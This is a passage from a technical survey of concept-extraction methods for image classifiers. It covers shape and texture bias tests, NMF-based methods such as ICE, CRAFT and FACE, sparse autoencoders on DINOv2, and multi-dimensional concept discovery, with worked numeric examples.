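| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. CLIP is a method for training a network to match images with captions. The network trained with CLIP came closest to the human results.

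Burgert's team conclude that ordinary image classifiers rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The 6-by-6 shuffle does impair the basic ResNet-50 more than the other treatments do, but the treatments were not equally strong. By the team's own measures, the texture filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while the shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. The team report similar patterns with a second treatment for each property, including a blur that leaves about 35% of the texture, so the unequal strengths probably do not explain the whole gap.

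The result also conflicts less with BagNets than it first appears to. In a 224-pixel image, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the larger pieces but only 28% with the smaller ones, so it seems to rely on patterns that mostly fit within a third of the image's width but not within a sixth. An eye or a wheel rim could be that size. Burgert's team would call such a pattern local shape, while in a bag-of-features account it would be one more local feature. Either way, this network relies fairly little on the arrangement of the whole object.

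Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that networks often recognised neither the shape nor the texture in the cue-conflict images. When they allowed all of ImageNet's classes as answers, an average network identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

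REFINED-BIAS, a proposed replacement for the cue-conflict test, has 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, from 20 categories that people and networks can recognise. The network's sensitivity to each property is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct answer in its ranking of all classes. If the correct answers come first, second and fourth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. A ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

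A value of 0.49 means that the network responds about equally well to shape and texture when each is presented separately. It does not indicate which the network would favor if the two conflicted. The value also depends on which categories the researchers chose, because the shapes and textures come from different ones. Still, these studies make it hard to maintain that a standard ResNet-50 responds to little except texture.

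The balance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on medical and aerial images. Removing colour reduced accuracy more for medical classifiers than for those in other fields, while removing texture reduced it most for aerial classifiers. An ACE-style list of textures might be a good description of a farmland classifier but a poor one of a vehicle classifier.

### Testing for global shape

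To show that a network uses the shape of a whole object, researchers need to change how an image's pieces are arranged while keeping the pieces the same. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

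ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.61%, and one of the same size trained to match images with text using SigLIP scored 77.78%. The two transformers have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a network uses global shape.

A network might use the new edges where the pieces meet as local clues. BagNets would be well suited to doing so, but they scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Doshi's team also tested how DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer, combines information. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when they blocked those close neighbours and left the distant patches connected.

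High scores on this test are strong evidence that a network uses the arrangement, because it is difficult to recognise both images in a pair without it. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the pictures are computer-generated paintings and their unfamiliar style may cause a network trained on photographs to fail.

Shape bias in the older sense is a poor guide to whether a network uses global shape, because networks can evidently learn to disregard texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. In Doshi's comparison, training on stylised images raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar result with shuffled patches, where a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy in much the same way as an ordinary one.

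A complementary test changes the texture and keeps the shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of 25 vision transformers to tell patches of an object from patches of background. The researchers then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours. Most of the classifiers still worked well, although those for networks trained on object recognition tended to lose more accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about shape, but, as with the accuracy of a CAV, this does not show that the network uses it to choose a class.

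### How concept extraction can miss a shape

A discovery method may miss global shape even if the network uses it. ACE separates an object's parts before passing them to the network. A coarse segment may still contain a whole animal, but stretching it changes its proportions, and most finer segments contain only a part. SPACE avoids the stretching, but its repeated patches turn any local shape into a texture, much like the rows of bottles in the cue-conflict experiment.

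CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut example, uses rectangular crops instead of segments. Fel and colleagues chose crops to avoid the artefacts from grey filling, and because many modern networks process crops during training. Each crop preserves the layout inside it, but the network never receives the whole of a shape larger than the crop. A direction that responds to the outline of a whole elephant may therefore be weak in every row of the activation table, which would make the method unlikely to include it in the dictionary.

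For convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, CRAFT also averages the activations over all positions. Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for "spout" and one for "handle". A picture with the spout on the left and the handle on the right has the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its mirror image has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so a method that uses only the averages can't distinguish them. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) describes a classification of this kind, in which a teapot and a vase share parts and differ only in the position of the handle relative to the spout.

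The effect of averaging depends on the layer. At the end of ResNet-50, the head averages over positions anyway, so CRAFT's averaging discards no information that affects the logits. A single channel there may still encode layout, such as a handle to the right of a spout. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network can compare neighbouring positions, so averaging removes information it would have used. Cropping can hide a large shape whichever layer is used.

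Ge and colleagues tried to restore information about layout. Their method, VRX, finds concepts with a version of ACE and records where each one occurs in an image. It then trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's predictions from the concepts and their positions, and scores both the concepts and the relations between them. When the researchers moved the wheels of a fire engine into the sky, the scores for the wheels' relations to the other parts fell. This shows that the second network responds to positions, which it receives as input, but the original classifier could make the same predictions for other reasons.

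They obtained better evidence by changing the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on three kinds of toy vehicle, each photographed in a single pose, and tested it on all three poses. Its accuracy was only 50%, and VRX attributed most of the errors to the relations between parts. Adding 450 pictures of the military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%. The explanation led to a useful correction, but a new pose also reveals different surfaces and parts, so the improvement may not come from spatial relations alone.

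Anagram pairs could test a discovered concept more cleanly. If its coefficient is high for the wolf and low for the elephant made from the same pieces, the concept depends on how the pieces are arranged. Researchers would then have to change the coefficient inside the network and check whether the score for "wolf" also changes.

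## Splitting activations into additive parts

Factorisation methods remove ACE's limit of one cluster per segment. They can describe an image region that shows a tyre and part of a logo as some amount of "tyre" plus some amount of "logo". Multiplying these amounts by the concept directions and adding the results approximately reconstructs the region's activations. Running the rest of the network on the reconstruction shows how much the description left out.

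### One equation, three sets of rules

Fel and colleagues treat clustering and factorisation as versions of one problem, which mathematicians call dictionary learning. Given a table of activations A, each method looks for coefficients U and directions V that minimise the total squared error:

‖A − U Vᵀ‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the real table and those of the rebuilt one. The methods differ only in what they allow U and V to contain:

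- k-means, the clustering algorithm in ACE, allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so it replaces each row of activations with the centre of its cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to each other but allows negative numbers.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out negative numbers in both U and V.

To illustrate these rules, suppose a layer has three channels, where stripes produce the pattern (2, 1, 0) and grass produces (0, 0, 1). Three image patches contain different amounts of each.

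| Patch | Stripes | Grass | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra standing in grass | 2 | 1 | (4, 2, 1) |
| Close-up of a zebra | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Lawn | 0 | 3 | (0, 0, 3) |

With two clusters, k-means groups the two zebra patches, because their activations are the closest, and represents both by their average, (3, 1.5, 0.5). The lawn gets its own cluster. The two zebra patches now have identical descriptions, so the grass around the first zebra is lost.

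NMF can keep both concepts. It recovers the stripes and grass directions and rebuilds all three rows exactly. Two PCA directions also rebuild the table exactly, but they are harder to interpret. Without subtracting the average first, PCA gives roughly (0.86, 0.43, 0.27) and (−0.24, −0.12, 0.96), and the close-up becomes 2.16 times the first minus 0.59 times the second. Both directions contain grass, and the subtraction cancels it out. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, say this kind of cancellation makes individual PCA directions difficult to interpret.

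PCA also finds directions in which the data vary, so its usual form, which first subtracts the average, may miss something that all the pictures share. Fel's team give the example that PCA might treat a dog's head as unimportant for the class "dog" if every picture contained one.

The main argument for NMF is that its directions tend to represent parts, because it can only add them together. With photographs of faces, for example, a direction that contained a whole face would add unwanted features to most of them, and NMF could not subtract those features. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran NMF on 13,232 face photographs with 49 directions, and the directions looked like parts of faces. A well-known experiment from 1999 had also produced noses, ears and eyes.

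### ICE: one row for every position

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced ACE's segments and clusters with a factorisation. Their method, ICE, runs whole pictures through the network and makes every spatial position a row of the table. At the end of ResNet-50, 100 pictures give 4,900 rows of 2,048 channels. Zhang's team write the factorisation as

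V = SP + U

In their notation, V is the table of activations, S holds the coefficients, P holds the directions, and U is the error. Every position in every picture uses the same directions in P but has its own coefficients in S. Arranging one concept's coefficients on a picture's 7-by-7 grid gives a coarse map of where the concept occurs.

At this layer, the head only averages over positions and takes a weighted sum, so the logit for a class splits exactly into a part that the concepts account for and a part that they miss:

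logit = mean(S) P w + mean(U) w + b

Here w and b are the weights and the constant for the class, and the means are over positions. The middle term is the part of the logit that the explanation leaves out. ACE has no equivalent term, because it discards many segments and cannot turn the remaining clusters back into a prediction.

### CRAFT: crops, and a second look at unclear concepts

CRAFT factorises a matrix with one row of averaged activations for each image crop, which the network processes by itself. In ICE, each row describes one position in an image that the network processed whole, so nearby objects can influence the row.

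Once NMF has found the directions, Fel and colleagues keep them fixed. To describe a new picture, they find the non-negative coefficients that rebuild its activations with the least error. This problem, called non-negative least squares, is much easier than the full factorisation. With the stripes and grass directions, activations of (6, 3, 2) give 3 units of stripes and 2 of grass, with no error. Activations of (0, 2, 1) give 0.4 units of stripes and 1 of grass, which rebuild only (0.8, 0.4, 1). An error that large suggests that the picture contains something missing from the dictionary, so the error is worth checking before reading the coefficients as an explanation. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining why a network scored one class above another, still uses CRAFT's factorisation and its method for new pictures.

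CRAFT's main addition to extraction is recursion. Toward the end of a network, images of the same class have increasingly similar activations, because the last layer has to separate the classes with flat boundaries. Fel's team argue that different concepts blend together in the process, which leaves some directions that nobody can interpret. When a concept is unclear, they take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, collect their activations at an earlier layer, and run NMF again. The new directions are sub-concepts of the original concept. They demonstrate the procedure on the class "parachute", and in their studies, most participants found that crops fitted the sub-concepts better than the parent concept.

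A concept and its sub-concepts are related only because the same crops contain them. Their directions belong to different layers, with different channels, so the sub-concepts don't add up to the concept, even though the word "decompose" suggests they would. Because only the top 10% of crops are used, a concept that occurs in 40% of the crops gets its sub-concepts from the strongest quarter of its examples, so the sub-concepts may miss weaker or less typical forms of it.

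### Whether ICE ties its concepts to a position

Fel's team criticise ICE in their CRAFT paper for working at the level of convolutional kernels, which they say makes its concepts localised. For example, they say grass at the bottom of a picture would be a different concept from grass at the top. *FACE* repeats the criticism.

ICE's equation does not support this, because the factorisation uses no information about where a row came from. Collins and colleagues, who had already factorised activations in the same way, call the table a "bag of features" because rearranging its rows would not affect the result. If grass at the top of a picture has activations (0, 0, 3) and grass at the bottom has (0, 0, 2), one grass direction covers both, with coefficients of 3 and 2.

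The criticism would apply to a method that put a whole picture in one row. In ResNet-50, that row would have 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 columns, and grass at the top of the picture would share no columns with grass at the bottom. A CAV trained on all the activations in a layer has this problem, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

ICE localises its coefficients, since it has one for each position. In their later comparison, Fel and colleagues describe ICE's concepts as localised because it factorises before averaging, and CRAFT's as independent of location because it factorises after averaging. This describes the coefficients fairly, but it does not imply that ICE needs two directions for grass.

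ICE could still end up with two grass directions for another reason. A network may represent grass under a zebra's legs differently from grass against the sky, because the activations at each position also depend on some of the surroundings. This affects CRAFT less, since a tight crop removes most of the context. CRAFT may well give cleaner concepts in practice, but the advantage would come from cropping the images, not from averaging over positions.

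### How much the rebuilt activations lose

Zhang's team use *fidelity* to mean how closely the network's output on rebuilt activations matches its original output. They measure it as the share of pictures that keep the same label, and as the relative error of the logits, which is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the absolute original logits. In the zebra example, suppose the head gives the three channels weights of 1, 0.5 and −1, so the original logits are 4, 2.5 and −3. After k-means they are 3.25, 3.25 and −3, a relative error of 1.5 / 9.5, or about 16%. NMF and PCA have no error here because two directions are enough to rebuild the table.

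Real activations need far more directions. Zhang and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on 200 species of birds, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, and clustering had the worst. NMF was close to PCA, though the gap widened as they added concepts. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF. Only the top five classes counted as candidates in this test, which makes it easier than choosing among all 1,000.

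They suggest that where exact explanations matter, people could accept this loss and use the approximate model as the classifier. The explanation would then describe the model in use exactly, but it would no longer explain the original network.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layer of three networks, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The table gives four of their measures. Lower is better for all except the share of zeros.

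| Network | Method | Rebuilding error | Share of zero coefficients | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| | k-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.98 |
| ResNet-50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
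| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| | k-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Fel's team call the second measure "sparsity" and define it as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but their numbers only make sense as the share that are zero. With 20 concepts, k-means uses one and sets the other 19 coefficients to zero, so the share of zeros is 0.95. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reports the same 0.95 for k-means with 20 concepts, along with 0.00 for PCA and 0.63 for NMF.

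The order of the rebuilding errors, with PCA lowest and k-means highest, follows from each method's rules. PCA gives the smallest squared error that any set of directions of the same size can achieve. When activations contain no negative numbers, every k-means solution also satisfies the rules of NMF, so the best NMF solution is at least as good. The rules don't determine the size of the gaps. The gap between PCA and NMF is only 0.02 or 0.03, so banning negative numbers adds little error compared with using so few directions. Both methods have large errors. If relative ℓ2 is the length of the error divided by the length of the activations, as the name suggests, NMF's 0.57 for ResNet-50 leaves about a third of the squared length unexplained.

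To measure stability, the researchers extracted concepts from different subsets of the pictures, paired the most similar directions and compared them. PCA was much less stable than the other methods. One likely reason is that when two directions account for similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate both. The last column shows how far a rebuilt row is from the nearest real one. PCA can produce negative activations that the network never would, and it scores worst in all three networks, though the difference is tiny in MobileNetV2. A fifth measure compares the overall distribution of real and rebuilt activations, and no method consistently does best on it.

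*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and MobileNetV2, using photographs of vehicles and close-ups of skin lesions. NMF again rebuilt activations about as well as PCA, and its instability was 0.07 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 to 0.39 for PCA. NMF's advantage in distance from real activations mostly disappeared. In ResNet-50, NMF scored 0.16 on the vehicle photographs and PCA scored 0.15. NMF's main advantages over PCA are therefore its stability and its more readable coefficients, and both also appear on medical images.

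The case against k-means is weaker when reconstruction matters less. K-means was chosen over NMF for the 3D object model because it lost almost no accuracy (99.36%, against 99.25% for NMF) and did better on sparsity and on the study's measure of faithfulness. Unlike most classifiers, that model represents each object as a three-dimensional volume, so k-means might not do as well on the activations of an ordinary network.

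### Good reconstruction can still change the prediction

The equation weights errors in all channels equally, but the head gives the channels different weights. With the weights from the zebra example, an error of (0, 0, −1) raises the logit by 1, while an equally long error of (0.71, 0, 0.71) does not change it. A method that minimises only the squared error does not favour the error that leaves the logit unchanged.

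*FACE* reports how often this matters. The researchers began with images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt the activations with CRAFT and ran the head again. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. They also compared the full set of class probabilities before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c) / q(c))

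Here p(c) and q(c) are the original and new probabilities of class c. For example, if there are two classes and the probability of the correct one drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. On ImageNet, ICE reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT (squared error of 0.296 against 0.451), but its reconstructions changed the predictions more (divergence of 0.359 against 0.240).

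The remedy in *FACE* is to add the divergence to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½‖A − U Vᵀ‖² + λ KL

The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The divergence on ImageNet then fell from CRAFT's 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2, and to 0.220 for ResNet-34, where the improvement was small. Some improvement is inevitable because the method minimises this divergence. Setting λ too high made the ImageNet results worse. The researchers did not test whether people find the new concepts as easy to understand as those from plain NMF. The new concepts might be harder to understand, because the method can now choose a direction that helps preserve the class probabilities even if it matches no visible pattern.

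### Which layer, and how many concepts

Zhang's team use the last convolutional layer, where concepts are most likely to be objects or parts and each concept has the same effect on the logit in every picture. Fel and colleagues tested their measures on successive blocks of ResNet-50 and also found that the last block worked best.

This is a good reason to start there, but the last layer may score better partly because its activations for pictures of one class have become so alike, and similar rows are easy to rebuild from a few directions. CRAFT's recursion is meant to undo this blending. Concepts found at the last layer can therefore have a low reconstruction error even if nobody can name them.

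NMF also requires activations without negative values. Many convolutional networks provide them because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Where activations can be negative, researchers need a variant of NMF, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses two on large vision models. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the coefficients, and Convex-NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. In the same experiments, sparse autoencoders, which can learn much larger dictionaries, achieved a better balance between error and sparsity.

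The method divides a picture more finely when it uses more concepts. Collins and colleagues showed this with photographs of a gymnast. One concept covered most of the body, two separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and four added the beam. There is no single correct number, since "limbs" and "arms" are both reasonable concepts. A single concept may also pick out the background instead of the object.

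Fidelity alone can't determine how many directions to use, because the best possible error never increases when more are allowed. With one direction per channel, NMF can return the original channels, which reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. *FACE* reports that its faithfulness scores rose sharply from 5 to 25 concepts and then levelled off, which gives some support to the common choice of 25. PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds a new one, but as Zhang's team point out, NMF finds a new set each time, so going from 10 concepts to 11 may change the first ten.

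Hossain and colleagues choose the number automatically, by scoring every option from 6 to 16:

Score(k) = (1/k) Σ D(i) − P(k)

Among the 10% of patches with the highest coefficients for concept i, D(i) is the share that come from the concept's most common class. P(k) is a penalty that grows when the concepts that separate the classes well mostly belong to one class. On the same skin lesion images, the rule selected 9 concepts for ResNet-50, 16 for DenseNet-201 and 6 for MobileNetV2. The last two are at the limits of the range searched, so a wider search might have given different numbers. The rule also favors concepts that belong to one class, which suits a model built to tell classes apart. But it would count against a concept such as "wheel" in a comparison of ambulances and recreational vehicles, even if the network detects wheels in both.

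### Why the same activations allow different concepts

Even with the layer and the number of concepts fixed, NMF may have several equally good answers. Fu and colleagues show why. For any square table Q that has an inverse,

U Vᵀ = (U Q)(Q⁻¹ Vᵀ)

so new coefficients U Q and new directions Q⁻¹ Vᵀ rebuild exactly the same activations. Some choices of Q only reorder the concepts or change their scale, for example by doubling the stripes direction and halving its coefficients. These are harmless, although they do mean that a coefficient of 2 for stripes is not necessarily "more" than a coefficient of 1 for grass. The rule against negative numbers excludes many of the other choices, but often not all of them.

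The zebra example has only one solution, apart from order and scale, because the close-up contains only stripes, the lawn contains only grass, and each concept has a channel that the other does not use. Suppose instead that the close-up also shows one unit of grass and that a striped animal on the lawn adds one unit of stripes. The activations become (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3). The stripes and grass directions still reconstruct them exactly, but so do the directions (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3), with coefficients of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 1). A person would see this second pair as "stripes with a little grass" and "grass with some stripes", and neither direction would show the separate effect of grass on the logit.

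Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee a single answer. One of them, separability, resembles the original example, where some rows contain only one concept. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both the coefficients and the directions a strong condition that most data sets do not meet. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a weaker condition, that both tables be "sufficiently scattered". Small crops probably help, since a tight crop of a zebra's coat may contain no grass, but they can't separate two properties that always occur together, such as a zebra's black and white stripes.

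The computation adds a further source of variation, because finding the best NMF solution is intractable in general. CRAFT alternates between improving the coefficients with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the coefficients fixed. It ends at a solution that no small change would improve, though a better one may exist. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs but warned that they have no formal guarantee that the solution is unique. Agreement between runs is some evidence that the computation is stable, but runs that start from similar values can all reach the same dictionary even when others are equally valid. Varying the starting values as well as the pictures would be a stronger check, and a concept that still appears when both change is a better candidate for a name.

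## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that need more than one direction

CRAFT and ICE learn a small dictionary for each class, often about 25 concepts found in pictures of that class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. It can learn thousands of directions from a whole image collection, and researchers use the same directions to explain every class.

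### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which is separate from the classifier's encoder part h, and a decoder. The encoder turns a list of activations a into coefficients z, one per concept, and the decoder uses the coefficients to rebuild the activations:

z = σ(a W + b)

â = z D

W and b are learned weights. The rows of D are the concept directions, and σ is a function that sets most coefficients to zero and leaves none negative. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the squared error plus, in the oldest version, a charge for every unit of coefficient:

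‖a − â‖² + λ Σ z(i)

Other versions limit the number of non-zero coefficients directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest and discards the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE discards any coefficient below a threshold.

For example, the zebra standing in grass has activations (4, 2, 1). Suppose the encoder's raw outputs are 2.1 for stripes, 0.9 for grass, 0.2 for water and −0.5 for sky. With K = 2, the encoder keeps only stripes and grass. The decoder adds 2.1 × (2, 1, 0) and 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) to get (4.2, 2.1, 0.9), which has a squared error of 0.06.

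NMF has to solve an optimisation problem to find the coefficients of a new picture, whereas an SAE computes them in one forward pass. SAEs also scale well because they can train on small batches of data. Training in *Archetypal SAE* took 50 passes through ImageNet, each supplying over 250 million image patches from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

The encoder is fast, but its coefficients may not be the best ones for the dictionary. SAE directions can also contain negative numbers, which NMF forbids, so two active concepts can partly cancel each other, as in PCA. A measure of this interference was 135.7 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2 and 0.005 for semi-NMF.

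### One dictionary for every class

With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 directions, about as many as a large SAE. But it would find separate "wheel" directions for police vans and ambulances, each from a different set of pictures. An SAE's shared dictionary lets both classes use the same entry, which makes them easier to compare.

If only a linear classifier follows the layer, a concept's average contribution to a class is its average coefficient times the dot product of its direction with the class weights. With the weights from the zebra example, (1, 0.5, −1), the dot product for the stripes direction is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so an average coefficient of 1 adds an average of 2.5 to the logit. The weights and average coefficient would differ for another class, but the stripes direction would be the same.

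Sharing also has drawbacks. Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of entries by hand, so people look only at the few that rank highest for a class. And a property that matters in only a handful of pictures, such as ski pants in pictures of shovels, may not get its own entry, because the entries have to cover the whole collection.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

The directions an SAE finds depend heavily on the random seed used in training. *Archetypal SAE* trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the seed. It paired the directions from different runs to maximize their average cosine similarity, and used that average as the stability score. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Coherence normally means the similarity of the two most similar directions in a dictionary.

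| Method | Variation explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a charge on coefficients | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The researchers read a stability of about 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts survive a second run and the rest are new. The average would be the same if every concept had turned by about 60 degrees. Either way, the explanation of a class can change between runs. For example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where its best match had a similarity of 0.58.

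The remedy is to tie the directions to real activations. An archetypal SAE first uses k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, which form the rows of a table C. Each concept direction must then be a weighted average of these centres:

D = M C

The weights in each row of M are non-negative and add up to 1. With two centres, (4, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 3), and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the direction would be (3, 1.5, 1.5). The relaxed version in the table lets each direction move slightly away from the average, which makes its reconstruction as good as that of an ordinary TopK SAE.

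Stability rises substantially, from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy, but some of the gain may come from how the directions are initialised. In the published code, every direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the same centres start from the same dictionary. The coherence column also shows that archetypal dictionaries contain pairs of very similar directions. These are easier to match between runs, which may account for some of the gain too.

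Two further tests check whether the directions are the right ones. The first finds the dictionary entry closest to each class's weights and averages the similarities. For ResNet-50 with 32,000 entries, the average was 0.31 for a TopK SAE and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. This shows that the archetypal directions are more relevant to the classifier, but a perfect score would not be ideal for an explanation, because the dictionary would then have an entry for each class. Explaining "rabbit" with a rabbit entry would not show the role of features such as ears or fur.

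The second test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. The researchers checked whether a single concept was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE was 81% accurate and the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94% accurate. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds because, if every object is equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

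### What a dictionary of DINOv2 contained

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an archetypal SAE to learn 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, with only eight active per patch. DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so they trained linear classifiers on its activations and measured which concepts each task used.

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It stopped being active when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so it did not depend on the background alone. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts because they seem to encode that the object is present but not in this patch.

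This can mislead anyone who explains a class by looking at where its concepts are active. Someone who saw grass highlighted around a rabbit would probably conclude that the classifier relies on grass, and might try to correct a bias that does not exist. Removing the rabbit and checking the coefficient again shows the mistake.

Other concepts do not correspond to any place in the image. DINOv2 processes each picture as 256 patches and a few extra tokens, including four "registers" that belong to no patch. Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers and appeared to represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A method that describes concepts only through image crops would have difficulty finding them.

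The other tasks used different parts of the dictionary. For segmentation, which labels each region of an image, the 50 most important concepts all marked the edges of objects. For depth estimation, the main groups of concepts responded to perspective lines, shadows and sudden changes in fine detail. Classification used a larger and more varied set of concepts than either.

The dictionary's geometry was also unexpected. Fel and colleagues found clusters of similar directions, and pairs of directions that were almost opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. This differs from the linear representation hypothesis, the usual justification for SAEs, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set and that these directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Three concepts that encode position in the image were also not sparse, because they were active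 across the whole collection. The clusters may partly reflect the method, given how similar archetypal directions were in the earlier comparison.

The researchers propose that a patch is a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few landmarks. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. This would suit transformers, in which each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds the heads' outputs together. A concept would then be a bounded region, so a coefficient could not grow without limit to mean "more and more rabbit".

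### Giving each concept its own subspace

A concept may need several directions even in a convolutional network. Tyres can have spokes or solid hubs, and a network need not represent both along one direction. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* therefore defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions in any amounts, including negative ones.

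MCD collects the activations at each position in the chosen pictures and approximates each one using as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same subspace can be built from each other with few terms, so MCD groups activations according to which others were used to build them. PCA then finds a set of directions for each group, with a standard rule for how many to keep. One more subspace, at right angles to all the concepts, contains whatever they leave out.

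Suppose a layer has three channels and the "wheel" concept covers the first two. Activations of (3, 4, 2) split into a wheel part, (3, 4, 0), and a remainder, (0, 0, 2). The concept's strength is the length of the wheel part, 5. Its contribution to the logit is the dot product of the wheel part with the class weights, so if the first two weights are 1 and −0.5, the wheel contributes 3 − 2 = 1. The contributions of the wheel part and the remainder add up to the logit, apart from the constant.

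A different wheel, (1, 4, 0), would contribute 1 − 2 = −1. The same concept can therefore support the class in one picture and count against it in another, which cannot happen at the last layer to a single direction with non-negative coefficients. Subspaces are more flexible as a result, but "wheels matter for this class" becomes an incomplete explanation, because the kind of wheel also matters.

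For a ResNet-50 classifying an image of a police van, MCD found concepts that resembled windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two contributed most to the logit, and only the remainder, mostly background, lowered it.

To compare methods, the researchers painted over concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell across ten ImageNet classes. With PCA, and with a version of MCD that forces its subspaces to be at right angles, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, apparently because both had put everything relevant into it. Among the other methods, MCD caused the steepest fall, ahead of ACE and a k-means version. The comparison did not include NMF, so it is stronger evidence against forcing concepts to be at right angles than against using single directions.

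### HU-MCD: concepts from segmentation masks

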